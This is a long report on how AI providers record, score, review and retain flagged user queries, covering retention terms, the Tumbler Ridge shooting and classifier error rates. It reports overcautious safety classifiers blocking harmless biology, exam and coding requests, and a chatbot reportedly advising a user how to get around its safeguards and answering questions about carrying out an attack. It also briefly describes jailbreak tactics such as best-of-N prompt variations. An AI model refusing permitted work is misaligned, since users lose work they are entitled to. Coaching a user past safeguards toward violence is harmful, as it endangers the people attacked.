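# The Risks of Keeping Records of Users Flagged for Dangerous AI Queries

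## What does an AI provider record when it flags a query?

AI providers are the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that rent the models behind them to other businesses. They scan what people type for signs of misuse, such as plans for an attack or a request for malicious code. Automated systems or human reviewers flag conversations and accounts that they classify as breaking the provider's rules. The flagged record is whatever the provider keeps because of that flag. It can include the text of the conversation, a score for how dangerous the text looked, a reviewer's notes, account details and the action the provider took. The retention period, the time before the provider deletes the record, ranges from about a month to several years, and for some records no provider has published one.

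A question about poisons does little harm if it stays in the asker's head, but a store that links many such questions to names, payment details and a judgment of suspicion is risky even if everyone in it is harmless. Thieves can copy the store, courts can demand it, and the company can find new uses for it.

### One query, step by step

A novelist with an ordinary chatbot account who is writing a village murder mystery might ask how a poisoner in the 1950s could have kept the doctor from noticing. No company publishes a full account of how it handles such a question, but the companies' partial accounts fit together reasonably well.

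The provider links the novelist's question to the novelist's name before any system has judged it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, lists what the company collects from account holders: name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, prompts, IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time of each request and device identifiers.

A program called a classifier then sorts the question by kind of harm and outputs a safety score, which is a number or a label. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers alongside other automated tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service and says that the classifiers there check both the prompt and the reply and assign severity levels. The score contains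 no name, but it has to be linked to a request or an account to be useful. OpenAI's abuse logs may hold prompts, replies and classifier outputs together, according to its guide to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models.

Microsoft gives a single question less weight than a series of them. It scores how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) raise the score. A novelist who spends three weeks writing about a poisoning, asks about doses, gets a refusal and rephrases the question as fiction can leave much the same trace as someone looking for a way around the rules.

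A bad enough score leads to a review. Microsoft first gives a sample of flagged prompts to another AI model, and an employee may review them if that model isn't confident enough. Those employees look up conversations by request number, from secured workstations and with a team manager's approval, according to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, describes authorised staff who confirm or correct the classifier's decision on an internal review platform. Neither company says whether reviewers also write free-form notes. But the decision has to be recorded, if only so that a colleague can handle an appeal, and that record is linked to the same request and therefore to the same customer.

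OpenAI may then warn the novelist, restrict the account or close it. It considers past and repeat violations when it decides, so it must keep some history of them. Google can start with an email and, for serious violations, end by closing access to the Gemini API and other Google services. An appeal adds to the file, since OpenAI considers any further information the user sends. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action, but it does not promise there to delete the flagged record.

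The novelist may also hear nothing about the flag. OpenAI says it "may notify" people when it acts against them, and it doesn't commit to telling someone whose flag led to no action.

### Five kinds of record

By this point the company can hold five different things about the novelist, and they differ a good deal in what they give away.

The text is the most revealing record. It can identify its writer even without the account name, because people paste in chapters, letters and medical histories. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account, but the text may still identify the user. The text is also the record most likely to clear the novelist, because it contains the rest of the plot.

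The safety score has no such context, and it can be kept much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for flagged conversations and seven years for the scores, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* repeats both limits for business customers. If Anthropic's system flagged the novelist in December 2026, the conversation could stay on file until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five of those years, the company would have the score but not the conversation to check it against. Anthropic does not say whether the score stays attached to an account for all seven years. If it does, the score is the hardest of the five records for an innocent person to contest.

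A reviewer's notes, or the decision alone if there are no notes, record an employee's opinion of the user. A later reader may give that opinion more weight than a score because a person formed it. None of these companies gives a separate retention period for reviewers' notes or decisions.

Account identifiers are the user's name, email address, payment details, IP address and device numbers. They are harmless alone, but they link the other records to a particular person.

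The last record is the ban list, a set of identifiers that a company keeps to stop people it has banned from returning under a new email address. Providers describe these lists poorly. OpenAI comes closest in its privacy policy, where it states that it may keep data about banned content or a banned account to protect its services from fraud, abuse and other violations. It does not specify which identifiers it uses or how long it keeps them. A ban list can work without any of the conversation, but it needs an identifier that a person cannot easily change, such as a payment card or a device. The company also has to keep the list after the account is gone, so a user who deletes everything may still be on it.

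### Current retention terms

Some published retention periods apply to all users. Google keeps all Gemini API prompts, context and replies for 55 days to look for violations. OpenAI keeps API abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, and xAI's *Security* page gives 30 days for requests and responses on its Grok API. These records mix dangerous queries with ordinary ones. Other periods start only when a query is flagged, and they tend to be longer. Examples are Anthropic's two- and seven-year periods and Google Cloud's 90-day limit for suspicious prompts.

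Providers can keep records beyond their usual retention limits. Anthropic normally keeps them for at most two years, but reserves the right, "in all cases", to keep conversations for as long as the law requires or as it needs to combat violations of its rules. OpenAI can keep API data beyond 30 days where longer storage is reasonably necessary to protect its services or any third party from harm. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* to delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request unless it must keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. In *Data retention policy in chatgpt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user named Sunny12 asked what that meant for flagged prompts after someone closes an account. The reply confirmed that the policy sets no fixed period. Sunny12 then asked which of their own prompts fell into the category, which the policy gives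 users no way to find out.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Legal duties, disputes, combating violations |
| Anthropic, API | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Legal duties, combating violations |
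| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No fixed period | Security and legal duties |
| OpenAI, API abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with open-ended extension | Legal duties, protection from harm |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | No separate period; up to 3 years after human review | Security, fraud and abuse prevention |
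| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | None stated |
| Google, Cloud platform, most Google models | No routine abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google, Cloud platform, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Approved projects may be exempt |
| Microsoft, Azure models | No number of days stated | No number of days stated | Approved customers are exempt |
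| xAI, API | 30 days | No separate period | None stated |

These terms are as of early December 2026, and they change. Google's Cloud limit for flagged prompts was set at 30 days in September 2025 and has since risen to 90. In July 2024, Anthropic applied its two-year rule to flagged prompts in consumer and trial services, and kept safety scores for seven years "for all products", whether or not a prompt had been flagged. Its present terms apply the seven-year period only after a flag, but extend the two-year rule to business customers. The best available figure for Microsoft is old and second-hand. A reply to Simon (2025) on the company's question-and-answer site gave a maximum of 30 days.

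### Consumer, business and zero-retention accounts

The type of account largely determines how much of this applies to the novelist. With a consumer account, the provider holds the user's name together with the text, and the user's main control is the delete button, which does not delete flagged material.

Suppose instead that the novelist uses a writing app whose developer pays for access to a model. The provider sees the developer's account and may not know who the novelist is. xAI asks platforms that send many people's prompts through one account to give each person a "safety identifier", so that an abuse report applies to that user rather than the whole platform. The identifier can be a meaningless string of characters to xAI, but the platform can presumably match it to a customer.

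The developer may also have a copy of the conversation. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of requests and responses that belong to the developer and are separate from Google's own abuse logs. Google turns these developer logs on by default for standard text-generation calls in projects created since 26 October 2026. They last up to 55 days, or indefinitely if the developer saves them to a dataset.

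Employers have similar powers. Google Workspace administrators can keep staff conversations with Gemini for as long as they like. In organisations that use Anthropic's compliance tools, transcripts of sessions run on employees' own machines are kept for six years by default. More parties can therefore hold a copy of what someone writes on a business account than on a consumer account, though each may know less about the person.

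Zero data retention, the strongest arrangement on offer, is a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and replies after processing the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's *API and data retention* define it in nearly the same words. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI offers it to approved API customers. The novelist could benefit only through an app whose developer had signed such a contract.

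Zero-retention contracts have exceptions, and the largest one concerns flagged conversations. Anthropic states that if its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, regardless of the contract. By default, it also doesn't offer zero retention for its most capable models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for them. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse logs under these contracts, but it keeps images that its scanner flags as suspected child sexual abuse material so that staff can check them. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also give a customer written notice that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention. It may then store what its classifiers flag and have people read it.

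Microsoft's version, modified abuse monitoring, turns off both storage and human review for approved customers. Automated checks can still run as prompts come in. Customers can check a setting to confirm that storage is off, which makes this the easiest of these arrangements for them to verify.

Google customers who want zero data retention must do much of the work of arranging it themselves. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the features that a customer must avoid or turn off. One of these, which draws answers from Google Maps, stores prompts for 30 days, and customers can't disable that storage while using the feature. Smaller developers have had trouble even applying. In the thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, T_tax asked Google how to apply, and several other developers made the same request. One of them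 quoted documentation in which Google promises that, after approval, it clears both the content and identifying details such as IP addresses before logging. Someone replied by pointing them to the same documentation and suggesting the Cloud platform for anyone who wanted to set the controls themselves.

### What the providers do not publish

The biggest gap is that none of the five companies discloses in its retention terms how many flagged records it holds or how many people they concern. Any figures a company releases for bans and appeals count actions rather than records, so they would omit flags that led to no action.

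The terms also omit the score at which a conversation is flagged, the share of flags that a human reviews, and the number of employees who can open a record. They don't specify whether a reviewer's decision is deleted along with the text, or whether a flag is removed from the file after a reviewer overturns it. For the novelist, the removal of an overturned flag may matter more than any of the published retention periods. Without a count of flagged users, nobody outside these companies can tell whether a single theft of records would expose thousands of people or millions.

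## Why do providers keep these records?

A provider could remove most of that danger by deleting each prompt as soon as its model had answered. It would then have to judge each request without knowing what the user had asked before. It also couldn't recognise a user it had banned, explain the ban to someone who appealed, or help the police after an attack. These are real losses, but preventing them requires different kinds of records, kept for very different lengths of time.

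### Misuse that no single request reveals

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. A classifier that checks each variation separately may score them all as only mildly suspicious.

Larger operations are even harder to spot. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns that its classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. An extortionist might use one session to write a program that searches a network, another to sort the stolen files and a third to draft the ransom letter. The first session could look like a system administrator's work, and the second like an office clerk's.

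Providers also need records to detect stolen accounts. A thief's requests may be ordinary in general and unusual only for the customer whose account was stolen, so the provider needs some of that customer's past traffic for comparison. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports such thefts among its business customers and argues that a provider has to store data "for a meaningful period of time" to connect events across sessions and accounts.

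The same reasoning applies to violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations. A pattern can also clear someone of suspicion, as the novelist's earlier chapters might if the company still has them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic acted on this argument by requiring at least 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, beginning with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule did not affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Business customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models but had to turn on storage wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

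Anthropic paired the rule with limits on access. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can also hold their own encryption keys. Anthropic normally deletes the conversations after 30 days, but it can keep flagged ones for two years.

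The logic is sound, but Anthropic has given outsiders little information to measure the benefit. It reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but doesn't say how many attacks it caught through stored traffic that checking each request separately would have missed. Its announcements also don't explain why the period is 30 days rather than 10 or 90. Detecting hundreds of prompt variations sent in an afternoon requires a day or two of storage. An espionage campaign could last longer than a month, and its operators could read the retention policy and plan around it.

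Customers objected quickly. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. According to Anthropic, many customers disliked having to trust another company with their data, because they would have to notify their clients and amend contracts. Some also work under rules that don't permit Anthropic's reviewers to read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

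Anthropic made concessions in August and September. The Stack reported in August that Anthropic was working on a way for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves. With the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero data retention until it was ready. OpenAI had already announced its own alternative, Private Safety Processing. The 30-day default remains in place, and Anthropic applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, offering the same temporary exemption for customers' internal use.

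That exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument that storage was necessary for these models, partly because business accounts can be stolen. Anthropic then let some business customers go without storage for months, most likely because large regulated firms have their own security teams and it judged the added risk tolerable for a while. Its longer-term plan still involves a store of recent traffic, so Anthropic still holds that someone should keep the records, though it has compromised on who. The novelist, who was on a consumer plan, was never offered a choice.

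### Bans, appeals and better classifiers

A ban does little if the user can simply open a new account. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To do this, it needs a list of banned users, with a short note of why each was banned so that staff can treat a would-be attacker differently from a spammer.

A user appealing a ban has to argue about what they wrote, so the appeal depends on the record of the conversation. Deleting that record quickly can therefore hurt an innocent user if the ban stays in place. Deleting the ban at the same time would solve that problem, but the provider would lose its protection against people who really were dangerous.

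Auditors also need records. Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the only people examining the companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. An outside auditor could check whether reviewers treat similar cases alike, but only if the company has kept a sample of cases.

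The company can also use the records to improve its classifiers, which doesn't require users' names. Each time a reviewer overturns a flag, the company gains an example of a harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flagged. To find dangerous conversations that the classifier missed, the company has to examine some that it never flagged, which is an argument for also storing a sample of ordinary traffic.

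### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which makes them available to police. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material.

Once a provider has filed a report, the REPORT Act of 2024 requires it to preserve the contents for one year, up from 90 days. It must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that could give context about the material or the person. A provider may keep the contents longer if the purpose is to reduce the online sexual exploitation of children. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed changes to this system, including better reports from providers and updated laws on AI-generated material, according to Bloomberg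 Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026).

This reporting duty is the firmest reason for keeping records, but it is narrow. The statute specifies what material must be reported, who receives the report and how long the records must be kept. It can't justify storing questions about poisons or malicious code for years. Federal law has no comparable duty to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting, so providers have set their own threshold for reporting one.

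### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to make a referral, which is a report to the police that no authority has ordered. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see at the time.

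TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees debated whether to contact Canadian police. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided that the case fell below the threshold.

The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users failed to catch. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. At the local secondary school she killed five pupils and an education assistant, and then herself.

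OpenAI found the second account after the shooter's name was released, and told police about it. According to court papers described in CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), the FBI told Canadian investigators on 15 February that OpenAI had found two accounts, and on 6 March a judge gave the company 14 days to hand over the records of both.

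O'Leary also wrote in her letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that the company no longer requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it considers a referral. She said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported.

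The families of seven victims sued in April. On 2 September, people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints, which make the more damaging claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and its global affairs team, responsible for public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. On the same day, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

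Canadian politicians have concentrated on the decision to refer chats to the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, told reporters that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum, CP24 (2026) reported. The federal government's Bill C-34 would require less. It would make chatbot companies disclose their criteria for passing chats to the RCMP, the national police, "if any exist", according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The article objects that companies will still treat the clause as encouragement to report sensitive chats. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in late September that Parliament would take up AI safety in its autumn sitting, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge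 ChatGPT reports* (2026) could not establish whether he meant Bill C-34 or another bill.

### Would longer storage have changed the outcome?

Keeping records longer probably would not have helped, because OpenAI's reviewers had the conversation in front of them in June 2025, when the decision mattered. The company also seems to have kept it. Eight months later O'Leary could state how the new criteria would apply to the account, which would be hard to do without the text or detailed notes, and in March the police could still seek its records. Longer retention would not have fixed the problem, whether managers overruled OpenAI's own experts who read the danger correctly, as the plaintiffs claim, or its criteria at the time were too strict, as OpenAI's account implies.

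The second failure was that OpenAI didn't recognize the shooter's new account. O'Leary doesn't explain how OpenAI found this account, but the shooter's name seems to have been enough to start from, so the company probably already held the data to connect the two accounts. Matching accounts automatically is harder than searching for one known person, because many people share a name and a banned user can change an email address. OpenAI needed to improve its ban list or make better use of it.

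Spotting the second account might have mattered a good deal. In September Mother Jones published what it described as conversations from both accounts, without disclosing its sources. According to the magazine's account, as summarised in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), ChatGPT advised the user on the second account how to get around its safeguards and answered questions about carrying out an attack. If that is accurate, a reviewer who had seen those conversations together with the June file would have had a much stronger case for a referral. This is a fair argument for keeping the text of a serious flag for some months so that it can be read alongside a new one, though doing so helps only if the company recognises the user.

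The stored text could also have helped if OpenAI had rechecked old files after loosening its test for reporting users. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the looser test was in force before February, OpenAI may have been holding a file that it was now supposed to report under its own rules, and a recheck could have led to a referral in time. The letter doesn't date the change precisely enough to tell. A company that routinely rechecked old files would also be reporting people for conversations it had already reviewed and decided not to report.

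Nobody can say with confidence that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the shooter. They had once been called to the family's home after she started a fire, and the lawsuits allege that officers had earlier removed firearms from it (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*, 2026). British Columbia argues that one telephone call could have prevented the deaths (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That is plausible, because a call would have given officers who knew this history a new reason to visit and ask about guns. But eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the earlier visits had not prevented it. The provincial coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, along with access to weapons and mental health care (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge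 mass shooting*, 2026).

The case supports keeping records for investigation after harm, even though these records saved no one. Without the records from the two accounts, police would know less about how the attack was planned, and the families would have only OpenAI's word for what its reviewers saw. Records that help victims can also be evidence against the provider, which gives it a reason to delete them early.

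### What each purpose needs

Few of these purposes require keeping the whole file, though providers tend to defend retention as a whole. No company has published the evidence needed to determine how long records should be kept, so these periods are rough estimates, except for the legal one.

| Purpose | Record it needs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse across requests | Text of all recent traffic, linked to accounts | Days for repeated jailbreaks, weeks for longer campaigns |
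| Recognising banned users | Identifiers and a short reason for the ban | As long as the ban lasts |
| Comparing a new serious flag with an old one | Text and reviewer's decision | Months, perhaps a year |
| Investigating harm | Text and account details from serious flags | About a year, longer if police or a court ask |
| Deciding appeals | Text, safety score and reviewer's decision | Until the time for appeal has passed or the appeal ends |
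| Auditing decisions | A sample of cases, without names where possible | Until the audit is complete |
| Improving classifiers | Corrected examples and a sample of unflagged text, without names | Until the company has tested the next version |
| Reporting child sexual abuse material | Contents of the report and related files | One year under US law |

Investigation is the hardest purpose to limit. An attack can come years after a conversation, so a company that wants to be ready for every inquiry will never delete anything. A one-year retention period would cover the eight months between the ban and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, but one case is weak evidence of how long such gaps usually are. Most flagged users will never attack anyone, and longer retention means keeping their records longer too.

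Anthropic's seven-year limit for safety scores is hard to justify by any of these purposes. Once the text is deleted, the score can't settle an appeal and is of little use to an investigator. The scores could help the company measure how its classifiers change over the years, but it could do that without linking them to accounts. The best argument for keeping the link is that it might reveal someone who tries the same thing every few years. A ban list could mostly serve that purpose, and it would include only people the company had decided to ban.

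## How often is a flag wrong, and what does it cost the person flagged?

Most of the people in these records are probably harmless. So few chatbot users are planning an attack that even an accurate classifier will flag far more innocent users than dangerous ones. No provider publishes the proportion of flagged users who are harmless.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. All the numbers in this example are made up. A classifier correctly flags 90% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are planning violence, is 90 out of about 100,090, or 0.09%.

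Employees then review every flag, upholding 80% of the correct ones and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Planning violence | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Upheld by reviewers | 72 | About 1,000 | About 7% |

The reviewers have made the list about 75 times more precise, but 14 of every 15 people on it are still harmless. They have also cleared 18 planners whom the classifier had flagged.

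Even if the classifier found all 100 planners, precision after review would rise only from 6.7% to 7.4%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would instead raise it to 42%, and so would having 1,000 planners rather than 100. Precision therefore also depends on the number of planners, which no company controls.

A list with 7% precision can still be useful, because police would want to investigate a one-in-fifteen chance of a real plot. Keeping the other 1,000 people's records for years is much harder to justify, and keeping the 99,000 flags that reviewers rejected is harder still.

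A flag often means only that a user broke the provider's rules. The novelist who rephrases a refused question as fiction may have broken one, and the flag is then correct by the provider's standards. But a provider deciding whether to call the police needs to know whether the novelist is dangerous, and for that purpose the flag is a false positive.

### Bans and appeals

The largest published figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It reversed 0.4% of its bans, or 11% of those that users appealed, but neither percentage is an error rate.

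One reason is that many of the bans have nothing to do with dangerous queries. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it doesn't support, and it gives no breakdown of bans by reason. Someone who hides their location to get access may be breaking the rules without asking about anything dangerous.

The other reason is that only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Some people who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules. Others may have opened a new account, moved to a competitor or never seen the notice. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as bans with one, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, but there is no good reason to assume they were. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic decided in 42,000 cases that a user should have the account back.

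The share of appealed bans that are overturned also changes quickly. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that from July to December 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The figures for the second half of 2024 in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) work out to about 4%. The rise to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, that its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or that the bans were of a different kind. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the reasons for the bans.

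OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests and child-safety reports, but not bans or appeals. OpenAI also reports enforcement figures for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so readers can't compare these figures with Anthropic's bans.

Independent checking is difficult even where the law provides for it. In the EU, users can take a dispute with an online platform to an outside body. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed to check whether the suspension was wrong. The user may no longer have a copy either. Reversals are common when users can ask for them. Platforms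 reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), though most platforms police very different material from a chatbot's.

### Error rates of safety classifiers

Research on the classifiers themselves gives better numbers, though for a narrower purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that a successor flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

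That is half the rate in the invented example, but it counts queries rather than people. Someone who sends 1,000 queries a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a flag, has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. This assumes that flags are random, which they aren't, because most people never ask about anything close to a weapon and a few do so every working day.

Judging by the earlier system's errors, those few are likely to be people asking advanced technical questions. When Sharma and colleagues tested that system on harmless chemistry exam questions, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the general questions and 26% of the graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers expect the problem to shrink as the technology improves.

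A company can also choose to accept more false flags. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and the company made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous answer by disguising the question, but it also catches more people whose questions are innocent.

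Users immediately noticed Fable 5 refusing harmless requests. Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch such requests but said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. An unsigned test from that month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and deliberately included several subjects close to dangerous ones, so its 36% block rate is not the rate an ordinary user would have seen. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports frequent refusals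 in a separate test, where Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted safety refusals as failures.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and a retrained classifier cut those blocks by about 85% that August. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic expected some false positives to remain.

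None of these figures measures the number of flagged records. A company can block a reply without keeping a record of it, and Anthropic does not explain in either announcement whether a block counts as a flag that starts its two-year and seven-year retention periods. If it does, a student revising for a biology exam in June could have built up a long record in one evening.

The closest available measure of how often flags are right comes from scanning for child sexual abuse material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, cites two small reviews. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021, and manual review confirmed the material in 31 cases, or 41%. Facebook studied 150 accounts it had reported and judged that the users behind 75% of them had no malicious intent. These users included people who shared an image out of outrage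 or as a bad joke and, the NZ Herald adds, teenagers who had sent intimate pictures of themselves to each other. Both companies were looking for images, many of which software can match against known files. A provider trying to detect violent intent from text has no such files to match against, so it will probably do worse.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Scientists are among the hardest flagged users to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked accounts whose work could support biological weapons. It had found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The users in its five published cases were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. That is suspicious, but scientists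 in an unsupported country who need the tool for ordinary work would have reason to do much the same. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't be certain whether any of them intended harm. If the company can't determine this after investigating a handful of cases in detail, a reviewer with a queue of flags is unlikely to.

People who build AI systems can lose access to their accounts because of data they have never looked at. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material, and Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he remained locked out for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

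The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 at the end of June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Writers who ask repeatedly how a character would commit a murder may also be wrongly flagged, as may students who ask about nerve agents for an essay.

People in distress may be the most worrying group. Someone who types that they want to kill their ex-husband is usually angry rather than planning anything. Someone hiding from a violent partner may ask how stalkers track phones, or how to buy a gun quickly. A reviewer can't dismiss such messages, because a person planning an attack might write the same thing. The reviewers who saw the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025 had to make this kind of decision. A reviewer who wrongly reports such a message could send police to the door of someone who had been trying to get help.

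### The father whom Google reported

The best-documented false accusation of this kind involves photographs rather than a chatbot. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco. In February 2021, his son's penis became swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so Mark took some with his Android phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up.

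The phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled Mark's account for "a severe violation" of its policies. The photographs had been flagged by Google's software, which can recognise abusive images that nobody has catalogued before. Human reviewers also judged that they broke the rules. Google reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as the law requires for apparent abuse material, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

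Mark had worked on a similar flagging tool at another company, and he assumed a person would look at his case and correct the mistake. He filled in the appeal form and explained the infection. Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

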